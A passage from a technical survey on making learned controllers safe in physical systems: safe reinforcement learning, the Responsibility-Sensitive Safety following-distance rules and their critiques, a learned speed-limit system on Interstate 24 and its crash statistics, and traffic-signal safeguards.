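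The new policy trains in the learned model, where a simulated run ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over. The final reward is a pessimistic estimate of the reward the cautious policy would collect from that point. The new policy therefore learns to avoid a takeover when it can safely collect more reward by continuing. A bonus for visiting uncertain states leads it to gather data that will make the estimates less pessimistic.

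The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every policy used during learning meets the expected-cost limit and performance approaches that of the best safe policy. It requires error bounds like those described earlier for Gaussian processes, and a cautious policy that meets the limit under all the dynamics the designer considers possible. In practice the researchers used a group of neural networks, for which they have no proven error bound.

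In tests on five simulated tasks where the dynamics changed between the initial training and the learning phase, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on all five. It performed as well as or better than any competing method that also stayed within the limit. It also worked on a simulated cart with a pole when its only input was a short sequence of camera images.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target behind three tyres. The cautious policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. SOOPER then learned on the real car, choosing actions 60 times a second despite delays in both the controls and the position measurements. Over five repetitions, it earned about twice the reward of the cautious policy, and the average cost stayed within the limit throughout learning. This is good evidence that a policy from an imperfect simulator can be a safe starting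 point, although the limit again applies to an average.

### Long trials and untested conditions

A strong argument for relying on testing is that a trial uses the real motors, floor and sensors, so it includes physics that nobody thought to model. If a robot walks for 1,000 hours in a warehouse without a fall, roboticists can be 95% confident that it falls less than once in 333 hours under the same conditions. The barrier filter on the simulated walker was backed by a theorem, but the walker still broke the speed limit in 37% of steps. For a machine like that, a long record of safe operation is better evidence than a proof whose assumptions fail.

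Control theorists answer that the record covers only the conditions that occurred. Suppose the warehouse floor is wet for one hour in 10,000, and the robot always falls when it is. A 1,000-hour trial has about a 10% chance of including a wet hour, but with 1,000 robots at work, one encounters a wet floor about every ten hours. Oh and colleagues similarly object to expected-cost limits because these can permit rare but catastrophic failures. They argue that a system should never have such failures within its operational design domain.

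The published hardware trials are much shorter than 1,000 hours, so they do little to resolve this disagreement. Engineers can narrow it by deliberately testing difficult conditions, though only those they have thought of. If the robot crosses a wet floor 300 times without falling, they can be 95% confident that it falls on at most 1% of such crossings, however rarely the floor is wet in normal use.

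## Other drivers as unknown dynamics: the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules

Unlike a wet floor, which does not react to a robot, other drivers choose what to do based partly on how the cars around them behave. A driver may make room for a car that signals early but close the gap on one that pushes in.

Other drivers' reactions are hard to simulate. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a hypothetical simulator that predicts one driving policy's accident rate almost perfectly. A new policy very rarely does something odd that confuses the people nearby and causes a crash. The simulator may not model that reaction, and nobody would have noticed the gap because the old policy never provoked it.

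A worst-case guarantee needs only a limit on what other drivers can do, but physical limits alone are far too loose to be useful. On a three-lane motorway, a car can have neighbours in front, behind and on both sides. If they all close in on it, nothing it does will prevent a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car could rule out such positions only by staying parked.

### Responsibility in place of prediction

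Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues work at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), starts from the duty of care, a legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A careful driver allows for hard braking by the car in front, but does not plan for every neighbour swerving at once. RSS turns five such common-sense rules into mathematics:

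1. Do not run into the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something that others give, not something to take.
4. Take care where the view is limited.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

A car that follows the rules is guaranteed not to cause a crash, but it could still be in one. If every road user follows the rules, there are no collisions.

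Conformal prediction relies on a record of past prediction errors, which may stop being valid once the car drives differently. RSS also avoids this problem, because it assumes a fixed limit on how hard the driver in front will brake instead of predicting what that driver will do. The limit applies however the car behind behaves, but it is an agreed assumption, and a real driver can brake harder.

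### The following distance

Suppose one car follows another in the same lane. In the worst case that RSS allows for, the car in front brakes as hard as the assumed limit. The car behind takes a response time ρ to react, accelerates throughout that time, and then brakes. The gap it needs is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during the response time, b_r is the braking it can count on, and b_f is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front.

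Take two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 6 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one. During the response time, the rear car travels 12.75 m and reaches 26 m/s. It then needs 56.3 m to stop, while the front car stops in 39.1 m. The required gap is

12.75 + 56.3 − 39.1 ≈ 30 m

The required gap depends heavily on how hard the front car is assumed to brake. If it might brake at 10 m/s², the gap rises to 38 m. With no limit on its braking, the gap is 69 m, because the rear car must treat every car in front as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not flow normally at such distances. They argue that regulators should set the limits, perhaps with different values for robotic cars, human drivers, and wet or icy roads.

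Overestimating the rear car's own brakes is worse. If they deliver 3 m/s² instead of the assumed 6, the required gap is 86 m. A rear car that kept only 30 m would hit the front car at about 18 m/s, just before the front car came to rest.

The two errors also differ in who is to blame. If the front car brakes harder than the agreed limit, the rear car may hit it without having broken any rule. But if the rear car's brakes are weaker than assumed, the rear car is at fault. RSS uses an agreed limit in place of knowledge about other drivers, but it still requires knowledge of the car's own tyres and brakes.

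### The proper response

Under RSS, a situation is "dangerous" when the gap is smaller than the required distance, and each car must then make a "proper response". The rear car may accelerate at no more than a during the response time. It must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it must stay stopped while the situation is dangerous. The front car may not brake harder than b_f.

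The proof is an induction like the one for backup controllers. The gap must become unsafe before a collision can happen. At that moment, the formula leaves enough room for the response, which ends either with a safe gap or with the rear car at rest.

RSS applies the same reasoning to sideways distance. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the distance that became unsafe last determines the response. When a car drifts towards one beside it, the lengthwise distance is already unsafe, so the sideways distance determines the response. The drifting car has to stop moving sideways, and the other car only has to stay in its lane.

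In dense traffic, a car works out the limit that each neighbour imposes on its acceleration and obeys the strictest. This is possible because the rules never require a car to speed up. If a car also had to accelerate away from a tailgater, it might have to brake and accelerate at the same time. At junctions, where routes cross, the basic rules produce contradictions, so RSS also defines who has priority.

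The fifth rule applies when another driver fails to respond properly. The car must then assume that the other driver will continue as before, and brake or swerve out of the way if it can do so without breaking its duties towards anyone else.

The theorem that no collisions occur assumes that every driver follows the rules, but people do not. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, therefore considers zero accidents unrealistic, but thinks the rules can help decide who is liable after a crash. Unclear liability discourages companies from deploying driverless cars, and a company could show that its car had followed the rules. This does not limit the number of crashes, which also depends on how often other drivers break the rules.

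### What the formula leaves out

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines the formula. Intel, which was using RSS in its test fleet with Mobileye, funded the work. Much of the analysis concerns one number, b_r, because many physical conditions affect it.

Slope affects how hard a car can brake. On a 10% downhill gradient, gravity reduces the braking of both cars by about 1 m/s², which raises the 30 m gap to 36 m. Curves also reduce the available braking, because the tyres use the same grip to turn and to brake. Suppose the tyres can provide 6 m/s² in total and the car takes a curve of 150 m radius at 25 m/s. Turning uses 4.2 m/s². Because the turning and braking forces act at right angles, about 4.3 m/s² is left for braking at first. Hot or wet brakes, cold or worn tyres and damaged actuators can reduce braking further.

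The front car may also stop faster than expected. Koopman and colleagues note that most cars are not designed to brake harder than 1 g, or 9.8 m/s², but better tyres or upgraded brakes can raise the limit. The formula would also fail if a boulder fell onto the road and stopped the front car.

A slippery road is less of a problem if it affects both cars equally. If both can brake at only 3 m/s², the required gap is 21 m, less than on the dry road in the example. The danger comes from a difference in grip between the cars. Koopman and colleagues describe a snowy road where the front car brakes in cleared wheel tracks, while the car behind is slightly to one side with its tyres on ice. An average friction value for that stretch of road would not show this difference.

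They also found a collision that the original formula misses. The formula compares only where the two vehicles stop, which is enough if the rear one has the weaker brakes, as the original proof assumes. But a car at 30 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² might come up behind a lorry at 25 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s². With the other values unchanged, the car stops after 75.3 m and the lorry after 78.1 m, so the formula requires no gap. However, the car gains 3.25 m on the lorry during its response time and another 8 m before their speeds are equal, so if the gap is less than 11.25 m, it hits the lorry while both are still moving. The corrected formula also calculates this distance and uses the larger of the two results.

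### Dividing the road into small regions

Using one set of cautious values in all conditions would make the car impractical. Koopman and colleagues describe an icy valley where the car in front slides down one side and partway up the other, then slides back into the car behind. Avoiding that collision would require a kilometre-long gap, which other road users would not tolerate on a warm summer day.

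They therefore propose dividing the operational design domain into many small regions, called micro-ODDs. Each region has its own bounds on friction, slope and other conditions. Engineers prove that the following distance is safe in the worst case within those bounds, which they can also test physically. If conditions fall outside every region, the car switches to a defensive mode, which usually means stopping.

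The table gives some of the distances they calculated for two cars at 25 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds and an acceleration of 0.3 g.

| Hardest braking by the front car | Own braking 0.05–0.1 g | Own braking 0.3–0.4 g | Own braking 0.6–1.0 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 g | 621 m | 26 m | 2 m |
| 0.5–0.6 g | 674 m | 79 m | 19 m |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695 m | 100 m | 41 m |
| Over 1 g | 727 m | 132 m | 72 m |

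A single rule for the whole table would require a following distance of 727 m everywhere. With regions, a car on a good road behind an ordinary car can follow at 41 m. A company could also start with a few very cautious regions, for example keeping the car below 20 km/h in most conditions, and add faster ones as its engineers prove and test them.

The safe distance for each region is mathematically proven, but the car has to judge which region it is in from sensors, maps and weather reports. If it assumes braking of at least 0.6 g and the road allows only 0.3 g, it follows at 41 m when it needs 100 m. The judgement also has to hold for the whole manoeuvre. In the first example, the rear car travelled 69 m between the start of the danger and its stop, and ice could begin anywhere along that stretch.

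Koopman and colleagues want the car to combine its measurements with prior expectations. A ball rolling into the street makes a child more likely to follow, so the car should slow down sharply. A bridge in near-freezing weather may be icy even if nobody has reported ice. The car can use warnings from other vehicles to adjust these expectations without fully trusting the warnings. It can also brake occasionally to test whether its own brakes have changed.

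They concede that this may look like moving the uncertainty from one place to another. But it lets engineers concentrate on one measurable quantity, the probability that the car has selected the wrong region. Suppose the selection is wrong in one minute out of 10,000, and the car in front makes an emergency stop equally rarely. If the two events were independent, they would happen together about once in 190 years of continuous driving. But an unexpected patch of ice or a spilled load can cause both at once, so the real rate could be much higher.

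### From road rules to formal proofs

RSS needs a separate rule for each kind of traffic situation, and it is easy to make mistakes when proving many rules informally. Hasuo gives the rules a common logical form, in which each rule consists of a condition and a proper response. The condition concerns future safety but refers only to present quantities, such as the gap and the two speeds, so a computer can check it immediately.

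Each rule then needs two proofs. The first must show that, if other drivers act responsibly, a car that begins the response while the condition holds will not collide. The second must show that the response is itself responsible, so that other drivers can rely on it. For the following-distance rule, Hasuo describes the second proof as an informal argument, because the five principles have no exact definitions.

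In Hasuo's version of that rule, b_r is the hardest comfortable braking, not the hardest possible. One published set of values sets it at 4 m/s², with a response time of 0.3 seconds. At 25 m/s, with the same acceleration and front-car braking as before, the required gap is 50 m. A car that can brake at 6 m/s² then has some braking in reserve if the road is more slippery than expected.

Proving that a complete driving system always follows the rules would be very difficult, so Hasuo recommends using RSS as the switching rule in a Simplex architecture. The unverified driving system, which can be a learned policy, controls the vehicle until the RSS condition is about to fail, and a simple controller then carries out the proper response. In situations that no rule covers, the driving system drives as well as it can, without a guarantee.

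*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) develops a logic for proving that such combinations are safe. Its basic statements have this form: if a program starts in a state that meets a precondition, and an assumption about the surroundings holds throughout, then a guarantee holds throughout and the program achieves a stated result at the end.

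They applied the logic to a car that has to cross two lanes and stop at a chosen place on the hard shoulder, with two fallbacks behind the main planner. The first fallback guarantees that the car reaches its stopping place without a collision, but only if the other vehicles keep a constant speed. If one of them brakes or accelerates, the second fallback takes over. It applies the ordinary RSS following distance and guarantees only that the car avoids a collision, assuming nobody hits it from behind.

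A system that can return control to the planner might switch back and forth forever and never finish the manoeuvre. Eberhart and colleagues prevent this by limiting the number of switches, or by setting a minimum time between them and an overall time limit.

In simulations with a research planner from the carmaker Mazda, the car had no collisions. It reached the stopping place in every run where the other vehicles did not brake. In one run where another vehicle did brake, the car abandoned its plan to merge ahead of a neighbour, slowed in its lane, then merged behind that neighbour and stopped at the intended place. The simulations tested the switching but could not show whether real drivers stay within the assumed limits.

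### The IEEE standard

In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on what a car may assume about other drivers. It sets out a minimum list of reasonably foreseeable behaviours that developers have to consider in safety models such as RSS. IEEE (2026) reports that a new amendment adds situations and types of road user, and that a 2025 guide helps companies apply the standard. The working group's eight voting members include Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia.

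The standard covers much less than RSS does. It leaves out errors in perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system, according to the IEEE working group's web page, *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*. Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, add that the standard does not prescribe how the car itself should behave or how to test for compliance. Two cars that meet the standard could therefore still be unsafe together.

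Testing every car against the same reference cars would not necessarily solve this. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with points on a plane, where two points are compatible if they are at most δ apart. Two points on opposite sides of a reference point can each be compatible with it but be up to 2δ apart, and so incompatible with each other. Similarly, two cars that always try to merge first could each be safe beside a reference car that yields, but collide with each other.

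RSS avoids this problem by giving every car the same rules for resolving conflicts. Li and colleagues object that such rules become harder to design as traffic situations grow more complex. The rules also apply less well to those already on the road, such as human drivers.

Researchers now use RSS mainly to assess driving and construct tests. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts it to driving functions that run on computers outside the vehicle. *ScenePilot* (2026) uses a less cautious variant of the RSS safe distances to generate dangerous but survivable test situations. It describes the original distances as intentionally conservative and notes that a car can sometimes steer around an obstacle when it is too late to brake.

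*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) builds on the IEEE standard but proposes monitoring what other road users can reasonably expect from the automated car, rather than what the car can expect from them. This matters because a person who misreads the car may react in a way that its safety model does not allow for.

### Reinforcement learning with safe-distance rules

Some researchers use these distances to train a policy rather than to override it. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, start from a known failure of simple reward functions. If an obstacle blocks the road and the reward penalises both waiting and crashing, the penalties for waiting can add up to more than the penalty for crashing. A penalty that applies only when the vehicle crashes also gives the policy no warning beforehand.

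Their reward adds a penalty that rises as the car gets too close to another vehicle. One part of the penalty uses fixed clearances, and the other adapts the RSS distances to the vehicles' speeds and accelerations. They also removed the penalty for running out of time, so that the policy can wait at a junction. In simulated intersections without traffic lights, the new reward reduced collision rates by 21% on average compared with other rewards, and the cars made more progress along their routes. The policy still had collisions because a penalty, unlike a switching rule, does not take control away from it.

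Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, use a similar safe distance to help determine the reward and to select which of up to 11 neural networks are active at each moment, with different networks for keeping and changing lanes. The networks choose among five actions: speeding up, slowing down, holding speed, and moving one lane left or right. Yan and colleagues report better safety and efficiency than competing methods in simulated motorway traffic.

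The simulator supplied the exact positions and speeds of the surrounding vehicles, so the car never had to estimate them. On a real road, overestimating the gap reduces the safety distance by the same amount. If the sensors show a gap of 30 m when the true gap is 25 m, the car in the first example is 5 m too close, although it calculates that it is just far enough away.

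## Learned traffic control on a real highway and at signals

Since March 2024, a learned policy has set the limits on 67 overhead speed signs on Interstate 24 near Nashville. The road carries about 160,000 vehicles a day and has stop-and-go traffic most mornings. The signs are meant to slow drivers before they reach a queue, but the highway authority can only control what the signs show, not how hard drivers brake.

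### How the policy chooses a speed limit

The signs stand about half a mile apart, 34 westbound and 33 eastbound. Each has its own controller, and all the controllers use the same neural network. Every 30 seconds, each controller receives five numbers: the average speed and occupancy near its own sign, the same two readings for the next sign upstream, and the limit just chosen for the next sign downstream, the one drivers will reach next. Occupancy is the share of time that a vehicle is in front of the radar sensor. The controller then picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The controllers choose in sequence, starting at the far downstream end and working back towards the approaching traffic.

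Zhang and colleagues trained eight controllers together in a simulator, on seven miles of highway with a busy on-ramp. The reward penalised high speed limits in congestion and favoured gradual reductions ahead of a queue and high limits wherever traffic allowed them. The researchers assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs, but a driver who slows down also holds up the cars behind, so the signs can affect more than 5% of traffic. The team then tested 34 controllers on a simulated 17-mile stretch with several rates of compliance, and ran the policy on live sensor data before letting it control the real signs.

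The 5% is an assumption about the dynamics, and nobody knows the true figure for every hour and type of weather. If the assumption is wrong, the signs may smooth traffic less well than in the simulator. The signs must still meet legal and operating rules, so the engineers enforce those rules separately.

### Four rules between the network and the signs

The first rule is the mask described earlier, which removes any limit more than 10 mph above the one at the next sign downstream. The network chooses from the rest. Limits can rise by any amount from one sign to the next downstream.

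Speed matching keeps the limits close to the actual traffic speed so that operators can explain them to motorists. It applies only to the network's extreme choices. If the network picks 30 mph, the software replaces it with the traffic speed rounded up to a multiple of 10, as long as the result is no more than 10 mph above the limit on the next sign. The software also uses the rounded traffic speed when the network picks 70 mph on a crowded road.

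The software then applies the maximum limit for each location, which is 70 mph on most of the route but 65 or 55 in places. Operators can set a lower maximum for roadworks.

Finally, the software removes isolated bounces, where one sign shows a higher limit than the signs on either side. In the sequence 30, 60, 50, it lowers the 60 to 50, the higher of the two neighbours. The version in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* used the lower neighbour, which would give 30.

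Suppose traffic is slowing towards a queue near the last of six signs, and the first sign has a maximum of 55 mph. The table lists the signs in the order a driver meets them, but the software chooses from the bottom row up. All figures are in mph.

| Sign | Traffic speed | Highest limit the mask allows | Network's choice | After speed matching | After maximum limit | Shown to drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
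| 1 | 58 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 55 | 55 |
| 2 | 47 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 37 | 60 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 46 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| 5 | 38 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 6 | 24 | 70 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The mask prevents sign 5 from showing 50 mph or more just before the 30 mph sign. Speed matching raises sign 3 from 30 to 40 because traffic there is moving at 37 mph. Sign 4 is then higher than the 40 mph signs on either side, so the software lowers it to 40. The driver sees 55, 50, 40, 40, 40, 30, with no drop of more than 10 mph.

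The order of the rules matters because a later correction can undo an earlier one. Suppose the network picks 70 mph for two neighbouring signs, and the downstream sign has a maximum of 55. The mask permits both choices, but the maximum then lowers the second sign to 55, a drop of 15 mph. This may be legal, since the 10 mph rule concerns signs that warn of slowing traffic, and a permanent 55 mph zone is not a warning. The traffic centre's software also checks the speed limits against the constraints before posting them.

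### What the rules guarantee

The mask is a very simple shield because it only compares two speed limits chosen by the controllers. Its guarantee therefore does not depend on whether drivers obey the signs, on the weather, or on the simulator's accuracy. It does assume that the software has no bugs and that each sign shows the limit it receives. Speed matching also relies on the radar, so a faulty reading could cause an unsuitable limit but not an illegal drop.

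These guarantees cover very little of what makes a highway safe. A policy that set every sign to 60 mph, even in front of a stationary queue, would satisfy all four rules. The mask would allow it, and speed matching would not correct it because that step acts only on choices of 30 and 70 mph.

Guaranteeing fewer crashes would require a model of how drivers respond to a lower speed limit, including those who brake sharply when they see it and those who change lanes to overtake someone obeying it. Nobody has such a model with proven error bounds, so the effect on crashes has to be measured.

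### Six months of operation

Between 8 March and 8 September 2024, the system made 34,032,683 decisions. The network's choice reached the sign without correction in 81% of cases westbound and 87% eastbound. Most corrections came from the six signs in each direction that have a special maximum limit. Excluding those signs, about 98% of choices in both directions needed no correction. CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* reports a total of 70 million decisions after a year.

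The 98% is an average over day and night, and for much of that time the road is clear and 70 mph is the obvious choice. In rush hour, the share fell to 93% westbound and 86.5% eastbound, again excluding the special signs, so the fixed rules made most of their corrections in heavy traffic. The figures also count a choice as uncorrected if the mask had already removed the illegal options, so they do not measure how often the network would have broken the 10 mph rule without the mask.

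Zhang and colleagues measured how well the signs warn drivers, using cameras that track every vehicle on about four miles of the route. They reconstructed journeys from 15 weekday mornings in June 2024 and identified each case where traffic dropped below 30 mph before the next sign. A warning counted as correct if the last sign the driver passed showed 30 mph. The learned policy gave a correct warning in 88.6% of these cases, compared with 74.4% for the older rule-based algorithm, which ran on the same data without controlling the signs. About 1.6% of the learned policy's warnings were false, meaning that traffic stayed above 40 mph, and the older algorithm's rate was almost the same.

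When the researchers checked the warnings against data from the same roadside radar that supplies the controllers, the success rate appeared to be 98%, but the true rate was 88.6%. The radar data are averages over 90 seconds, which blur short slowdowns, so the controller and the test missed the same events. Adding camera data to the controller's input raised the true rate to 94%.

The learned policy also reacted faster to unexpected congestion, such as the queue behind a crash. It lowered the speed limits less than a minute after the congestion began on average, compared with just over two minutes for the older rules. The traffic centre's own incident reports took more than nine minutes. Some of the centre's staff now check the nearest camera when the signs change unexpectedly.

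### The effect on crashes

Zhang and colleagues report preliminary reductions of 26% in the crash rate and 50% in secondary crashes, which are collisions that follow an earlier one. They compared the year before the variable speed limits began on 20 June 2023 with the year after. They also separated crashes near signs showing a lowered limit from those near signs showing the normal maximum. For the earlier year, they used old radar data to work out what the signs would have shown.

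| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest sign lowered | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Nearest sign at its maximum | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| All crashes | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The 26% appears to come from adding the 14% fall and the 12% rise. The comparison makes sense if crashes near signs at their maximum show what would have happened everywhere without the system. Even then, dividing one ratio by the other gives a reduction of about 24%. Total crashes hardly changed, although traffic grew by 6.6%.

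Chance could explain part of the result. The rates in the first row amount to about 221 crashes in one year and 190 in the next. If crashes occur independently, the difference between two such counts typically varies by about 20, so a fall of 31 is not conclusive. The fall in secondary crashes, from about 86 to 43, is too large for this kind of variation to plausibly explain.

A larger problem is that the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the learned policy. That policy controlled the signs for only the last three and a half months of the second year, and the older rules controlled them before that. The study also did not compare the highway with a similar one that lacked variable limits. The wider project added longer ramps, emergency pull-offs and lane-control signs between 2018 and 2025, according to the US Department of Transportation's summary *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart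 Corridor Strategies* (2026). Any of these additions could have prevented crashes.

Later and separate counts show smaller effects. USDOT's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) reports a 14% reduction in crashes, based on a year and a half of data. Roads & Bridges' *Tennessee DOT Smart Corridor Sees Decline in Crashes* (2024) cites a figure from the state's transport department, an 8.5% fall in crashes that injured or killed someone, which covers a longer stretch of the road and only the first year.

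Variable limits elsewhere have had similar or larger effects. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* cites an 18% fall in injury crashes in Belgium, years before a learned policy ran the signs in Nashville. USDOT's *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95* (2026) reports 22% lower rates of fatal and injury crashes in Virginia. So there is reasonable evidence that variable speed limits prevent crashes, but little evidence that a learned policy prevents more of them than simpler rules do. The best evidence for learning is the learned policy's higher rate of correct warnings.

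### One hundred cars on the same highway

The signs cannot force drivers to comply, though drivers who ignore them risk a fine. An earlier experiment on I-24 put learned controllers inside the cars. It ran on 14–18 November 2022, according to the timeline of I-24 MOTION, the camera network that recorded it. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a fleet of 100 cars, 97 of which ran a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The aim was to smooth out stop-and-go waves for everyone on the road.

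The policy in these 97 cars adjusted the car's ordinary adaptive cruise control, whereas the controller at the start of this reference chooses accelerations. It chose the maximum speed and one of three following gaps, of about 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. A small computer then changed these settings by imitating presses of the steering wheel buttons. The policy's inputs were the car's speed, its current settings, whether there was a car within roughly 80 m ahead, and a target speed from a central server.

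Several safeguards limited what the policy could make the car do. Software first restricted the policy's speed setting to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, and then to between 20 and 73 mph. At 50 mph, for example, a request for 20 became 35 and a request for 70 became 55. The manufacturer's cruise control then decided how to accelerate or brake, using its own radar to keep the gap. A person sat behind the wheel throughout, and the project hired and trained more than 150 drivers. If someone switched the system on away from the highway, it reverted to the standard cruise control.

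The limits on the speed setting are output constraints, like the rules for the signs. Keeping a safe gap is an outcome, and the researchers relied on the manufacturer's system for it. Lee and colleagues had also developed a version that commands accelerations directly. It gives finer control but bypasses the car's own safety commands, so it needs a separate safety layer to prevent rear-end collisions.

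Simulation had already exposed one failure that the safety layers would not have caught. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) tested a policy that saved a lot of fuel in stop-and-go traffic. On a clear road, it also saved fuel by driving slowly, which reduced the average speed of all traffic from 72 mph to about 50. They therefore combined it with another policy for high speeds. With 4% of cars controlled, the combination raised simulated fuel economy by 21 to 30% in stop-and-go traffic and left clear-road traffic almost unchanged.

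The results on the real highway are harder to interpret. The share of driving time with the controllers on rose from 38% on 16 November to 78% the next day, partly because drivers grew more comfortable with them and communication with the cars improved. The waves did not disappear, but the researchers had not expected them to with so few controlled cars. Lee and colleagues describe one wave that weakened as it passed two active cars, grew as it passed four inactive ones, and weakened again at the next group of active cars. This matches the theory's prediction, but it is one wave chosen from several mornings of traffic.

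Later analyses found local effects. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025) suggests energy savings of 15 to 20% around the controlled cars. In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) studied a single car that used a hand-designed controller in the same experiment. The car drove in one of the highway's four lanes and reduced both swings in speed over time and differences in speed between vehicles. This result shows that smoothing traffic does not require a learned policy.

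The test was far too short to measure crash risk. If all 100 cars had driven at 50 mph for three hours on each of the five days, they would have covered 75,000 miles. Human drivers have a fatal crash about once in 100 million miles.

### Traffic signals

At a junction, the most important safety rule is that two crossing streams of traffic never have a green light together. Signal cabinets enforce this with a conflict monitor, a separate electronic device that checks the power going to the lamps. If it detects two conflicting greens, it disconnects the normal controller and sets the lights flashing, usually until a technician resets it. The monitor responds in the same way whether the conflict came from a fixed timer, a learned policy or a short circuit.

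Engineers also set several signal durations that a learned policy cannot shorten. A minimum green gives waiting drivers time to react and pedestrians time to start crossing. The yellow light must last long enough for every approaching driver either to stop or to reach the junction. An all-red period then lets the last car clear the junction. The policy chooses only which direction gets the next green and how long that green lasts beyond the minimum.

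The length of a yellow light depends on assumptions about drivers. Suppose they approach at 20 m/s, take one second to react, and brake comfortably at 3 m/s². They travel 20 m while reacting and 66.7 m while braking, a total of 86.7 m. A driver closer to the stop line than that should continue, and may take up to 4.3 seconds to reach it at 20 m/s, so the yellow must last at least that long. If the junction is 25 m wide and the car is 5 m long, an all-red period of 1.5 seconds lets the car clear it.

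On ice, with braking of 1 m/s², the same driver needs 220 m to stop. A driver between 86.7 and 220 m from the line when the light changes can neither stop before the line nor reach it before the light turns red. The signal still shows the correct colours for the correct times, and the conflict monitor detects no fault.

The fixed times do not limit queues either. Suppose ten cars a minute arrive on a side road, and the policy gives it 20 seconds of green each minute. One car can leave every two seconds, so the green clears ten cars. If demand rises to 12 cars a minute and the policy does not respond, the queue grows by two cars a minute. After half an hour it contains 60 cars and is about 400 m long, which may block the previous junction or back up onto a highway.

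A learned policy can also affect how often drivers run red lights. If it reduces waiting by giving each direction a green every 45 seconds instead of every 90, it also gives each direction 80 yellows an hour instead of 40. Roughly twice as many drivers will be near the line when the light changes and have to decide whether to stop. The policy could shorten the average delay but increase red-light violations while obeying every fixed signal time.

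Trials on real streets are the only way to find out how drivers respond. The British company Vivacity began one in Greater Manchester in 2020, using reinforcement learning to control live signals. Such trials can measure delays and queues within weeks, but only for the traffic demand that occurs during the trial, which may not include a stadium emptying or a motorway closure. Measuring the effect on crashes takes much longer. If ten junctions together have 40 crashes a year and a new policy prevents a fifth of them, engineers would need four or five years of data from both before and after the change to distinguish the improvement from chance. Cameras can count red-light violations much sooner, but engineers then have to estimate how many would lead to a crash.

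## Proof, safety cases and road experience as grounds for approval

Regulators cannot wait years for crash data before deciding whether a driverless car or robot may operate. They can ask for a proof, a record of past driving, or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### The argument for requiring proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of a sufficiently dangerous AI system should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee, and that tests alone cannot supply one. It compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but after engineers developed better theory, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

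Their proposal has three parts, which correspond to those of the stop-line proof. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, so it includes the dynamics. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety each option would provide if it worked.

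| Part | Weak options | Intermediate options | Strong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | 1: a learned black-box simulator | 3: a causal model that human experts have fully audited | 4: a model proved to be a faithful simplification of physics; 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Safety specification (0–7) | 1: the intuitions of human judges | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties | 7: everything people might want in every context |
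| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 3: randomised tests | 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Many methods for cars and robots fit on these scales. The neural networks that predict a robot's camera images are Level 1 world models. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is roughly a Level 3 specification. Running 3,000 simulations with random friction and payload is a Level 3 verifier, and an exact reachability calculation is a Level 9 verifier. The filter on the Nashville speed signs comes close to a Level 5 world model, because the signs follow the 10 mph rule whatever the drivers do.

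A high level in one part does not make up for a low level in another. For example, a Level 9 proof about a Level 1 model covers only a neural network's predictions.

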